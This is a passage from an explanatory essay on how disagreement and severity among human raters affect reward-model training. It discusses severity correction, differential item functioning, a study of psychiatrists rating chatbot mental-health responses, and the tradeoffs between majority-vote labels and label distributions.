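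The reward model ranked two responses in the same order as the rater 68.34% of the time, with or without the method. The method couldn't change this figure because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. Severity cancels in comparisons for the same reason. The correction matters for pass marks. If a rater's corrected offset is 8, their rating of 65 corresponds to 57 from an average rater who uses the same slope, which is below a pass mark of 60. Raj used the lines to predict ratings and didn't test converting ratings this way.

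However, PEBS did worse than the single line with only three ratings per person, and did better from five ratings on. Over the whole dataset, it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Another test used PEBS to predict coherence scores in the *HelpSteer2* dataset, grouping scores by prompt rather than by rater. The error fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B as the base model, but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. When the reward models were trained on verbosity scores instead of coherence scores, the error in predicting coherence fell by more than 40% for all three base models. Raj attributes the increases to an interaction between coherence training and the models' architecture, which narrows down where they occur but doesn't really explain them. A developer would have to check the method on held-out ratings before relying on it.

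### Is severity a bias?

These methods treat a rater's severity as something to remove. Whether that is right depends on why the rater is strict, which the formula can't identify because it contains only the sum b + s. A nurse who uses the "reject" button freely and a nurse who sincerely holds chatbots to a higher standard produce the same data.

The second nurse may be strict about painkillers because she has treated people with liver damage. If so, subtracting her severity would turn her verdicts into an average rater's and discard the opinion the developer hired her for. If she merely dislikes giving high marks, the subtraction would remove an irrelevant bias.

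If she uses the scale harshly, her labels for recipes and poems should be harsh too, while a medical standard should show up mostly in her labels for medical answers. Her labels for responses that the written policy clearly covers are also useful. If she rejects answers that the policy explicitly allows, she is applying a different standard from the one in the instructions, and the developer has grounds for correcting her. If the policy doesn't cover one-line warnings, correcting her verdict on B means choosing someone else's standard over hers.

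Demographic data is a poor substitute for data on individual raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses about gender, and men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But women disagreed with one another about as much as men did, with an alpha of 0.38 in both groups. Raj tested six characteristics of the PRISM participants and found that only gender was reliably related to their offsets. Gender explained less than 2% of the variation, so a developer who corrected for it would leave nearly all the differences between people in place.

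Any correction also needs a zero point, meaning a standard that counts as neutral. PEBS uses the average rater, so its zero point depends on whom the developer recruited. Sunkavalli set the zero point by matching the AI graders to a sample of human scores. At a pass mark, this reduced the worst-case share of false fails from 56% to 10%. It did not correct each model's disagreements about individual essays, and it assumed that the human graders had put the pass mark in the right place.

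### Consistent about the wrong thing

Raters may disagree because they are judging different qualities, whereas differences in severity are differences in how much of the same quality they require. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater might take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Even if each rater were perfectly consistent, averaging their labels would mix three different measurements.

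Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A question has it if people who see the same amount of the quality being rated give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Repeating items to measure consistency can't detect a lack of invariance, because a rater who interprets the question unusually will interpret it the same way again.

What can detect it is a comparison across items. Suppose two groups of raters accept responses at these rates.

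| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A difference in severity can't produce this pattern, because it would shift the log-odds of all four responses by the same amount. Group 2 is strict only about B, the shortest response, and even prefers C to it. Perhaps these raters take "acceptable" to mean "thorough". This comparison is called differential item functioning, and Sachdeva and Boudol use a version of it when they search for questions on which a model departs from its overall severity.

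Such a test identifies the item but doesn't explain why the groups differ on it. Group 2 may have misread the instructions, or may believe on reflection that a terse warning doesn't protect anybody. Finding out requires asking them, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, noting that the remedy depends on the answer. If raters read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question. If they read it the same way but hold different values, a better question will only show the disagreement more clearly.

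### Three psychiatrists

The most detailed recent attempt to separate these causes used raters who could be expected to agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. After spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, each psychiatrist independently rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using detailed written descriptions of each score.

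The researchers report alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. Under the guideline they follow, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Quality | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers about the chatbot's limits | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Seriousness of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
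| Clinical correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| All eight qualities pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 |

These figures are low for trained specialists with a shared rubric. Disagreement was somewhat greater for dangerous subjects. Ratings differed from the average of the three by about 0.60 points for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD.

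The raters disagreed partly because some scored more severely than others. One psychiatrist, Rater A, gave an average score of 4.19, while another, Rater C, averaged 3.64. For disclaimers the gap was much wider (3.82 against 2.13), and Rater C gave 92% of all responses a 2.

A constant gap between raters explains the negative alpha for disclaimers better than the researchers' interpretation that one rater scored low when the others scored high. Alpha goes below zero when one rater is consistently stricter, as with the two raters who always give 4 and 2. The ICC for disclaimers is small but positive, which implies that the ratings rose and fell together slightly once each rater's average is subtracted. The researchers also report that Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Rater A gave a 4, but this adds little because Rater C gave a 2 so often overall.

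Coefficients can also be low because the responses were all about equally good. The ICC compares disagreement with the differences between responses, so it falls when those differences are small, just as kappa falls when violations are rare. On the two harm scales, Rater C averaged 4.73 and 4.78, close to the end of the scale, which leaves little variation for raters to agree on. Disagreement on these scales was modest, at 0.36 to 0.55 points depending on the chatbot.

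The paper is inconsistent about whether high harm scores are good or bad. Its description of the rubric makes 5 the best score on every scale, but its discussion of Rater C treats high harm scores as a sign of more harm. If 5 is best, which seems more likely because the responses came from leading chatbots, Rater C was the strictest of the three about disclaimers and the most lenient about harm. In that case, a single severity value wouldn't describe this rater, and a correction like PEBS that used one offset for all eight qualities would make some of the ratings worse.

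The interviews afterwards are more informative than the coefficients. Rater A looked first for whether a response could hurt someone, and passed most responses that didn't. Rater B cared about whether a user would go on to seek help, and objected to replies so cold that the person would close the chat. Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances that a chatbot can't see. On disclaimers, Rater C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

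Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't remove it. That seems only partly right for disclaimers. Whether a response says that it comes from an AI is a factual question, and a rubric that required the reminder would probably have produced near-perfect agreement, as detailed criteria did for hateful tweets. It would also have settled the dispute in Rater C's favour. The people who write the rubric would still have to decide, openly, whether a chatbot owes a distressed user that reminder.

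The researchers acknowledge that three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession. Each psychiatrist rated every response only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was chance error. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings afterwards, and people are good at finding principles to fit what they have already done. But the study does cast doubt on the common hope that a developer can avoid the problem by hiring experts.

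### What a majority can settle

The usual way to deal with disagreement is to ask an odd number of raters and keep the majority's verdict. This works well against chance error in clear cases. If 90% of potential raters would accept a response, and five independent raters judge it, the majority accepts it 99% of the time.

A majority vote among five raters works badly near the boundary. If 55% of raters would accept a response, a panel of five reaches the majority view only 59% of the time, little better than asking one person. A developer would need about 270 raters to reach it 95% of the time. For response B, which 62% accept, a panel of five returns "acceptable" about 72% of the time and "unacceptable" the rest.

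These figures assume that raters are drawn independently from the population whose view the developer wants, and that they don't share a misreading. Even a genuine majority may hide a smaller group with a consistent view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and treats combining labels as a choice about values rather than a neutral step.

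Taking the majority vote also discards the margin. A response that five out of five raters accept gets the same label as one that three out of five accept, so the reward model is trained to be equally confident in both. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts on the line between hateful and merely offensive, and argues that single labels make a classifier overconfident where people disagree. It tested one dataset and one small language model, and it presents the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. With three raters per post, a two-to-one split may also mean only that one rater misread the post.

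### Keeping the split

A developer can instead train on the share of raters who gave each verdict, using the same form of loss as for graded preferences. If 62% accept B, the loss is smallest when the reward model predicts acceptance with probability 0.62. If B is given the single label "acceptable", the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. The developer doesn't need to compute the share first, because training on each rater's label separately gives the same average loss.

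Ali and colleagues compared several ways of combining labels. They fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings and used another language model to measure how much less toxic the seven models' responses became.

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
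| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The researchers emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. Some of this difference may come from having more labels, since each response had about three ratings and a vote leaves only one. Requiring unanimity leaves even fewer labels, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses. The comparison between averaging and voting is fairer because both leave one label per response, and averaging did much better. An average still reflects a dissenting rating, such as a 3 where the majority gave 2. But lower toxicity doesn't show that the boundary was placed correctly, since a procedure that made models too cautious would also have scored well.

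The strongest reason to keep the distribution is that developers can wait to decide what is acceptable until they know what is at stake. If the prediction for B is 0.62, a developer can accept B in a general chatbot that requires approval from half of raters, and reject it in a hospital's chatbot that requires 95%. The system can also send responses near the middle to a pharmacist. None of this is possible if the data contain only "acceptable". Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating expert disagreement as a signal to hand a case to a person. Li and colleagues, who built PluriHarms, favour research that keeps and models disagreement, because disagreement can reflect diverse raters, ambiguous tasks or missing context.

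Averaging scores hides disagreement when raters fall into two camps. If one rater gives a response's disclaimer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, a score that neither would defend. Recording both scores at least shows that there are two standards to choose between.

One argument for a single label is that the chatbot must either send B or not, and users may reasonably expect it to follow one published rule rather than odds derived from a crowd. Where a developer has written such a rule, a dissenting label is often a mistake, and keeping it trains the reward model to be uncertain about something the rule settles. Recording the share of raters who chose each label can also give mistaken labels the same weight as correct ones. If four office workers accept an answer and a toxicologist rejects it because the dose could kill, the distribution shows 80% acceptance, even though a discussion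 would probably produce the right label within a minute.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can resolve their psychiatrists' disagreements, and warn that it may produce conformity instead. That worry is fair when raters disagree about how much risk to tolerate, because no fact would prove either side wrong, but it doesn't apply to disagreements about the dose. Discussion is worthwhile when someone may have missed a fact or misread the instructions. When the raters understand each other and still disagree, a forced consensus mostly reflects who argued best.

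A share of 62% could come from wavering raters, a strict minority, two readings of "acceptable" or two firm standards, and training a reward model on that share doesn't reveal which. To find out, a developer needs to know which rater gave each label. The Rasch model, PEBS and the search for items that groups read differently all depend on this, and the Rasch model and the search also need raters whose responses overlap. Storing a rater's identifier with each label takes almost no effort, but the identifiers can't be recovered from a dataset that contains only the winning verdicts.
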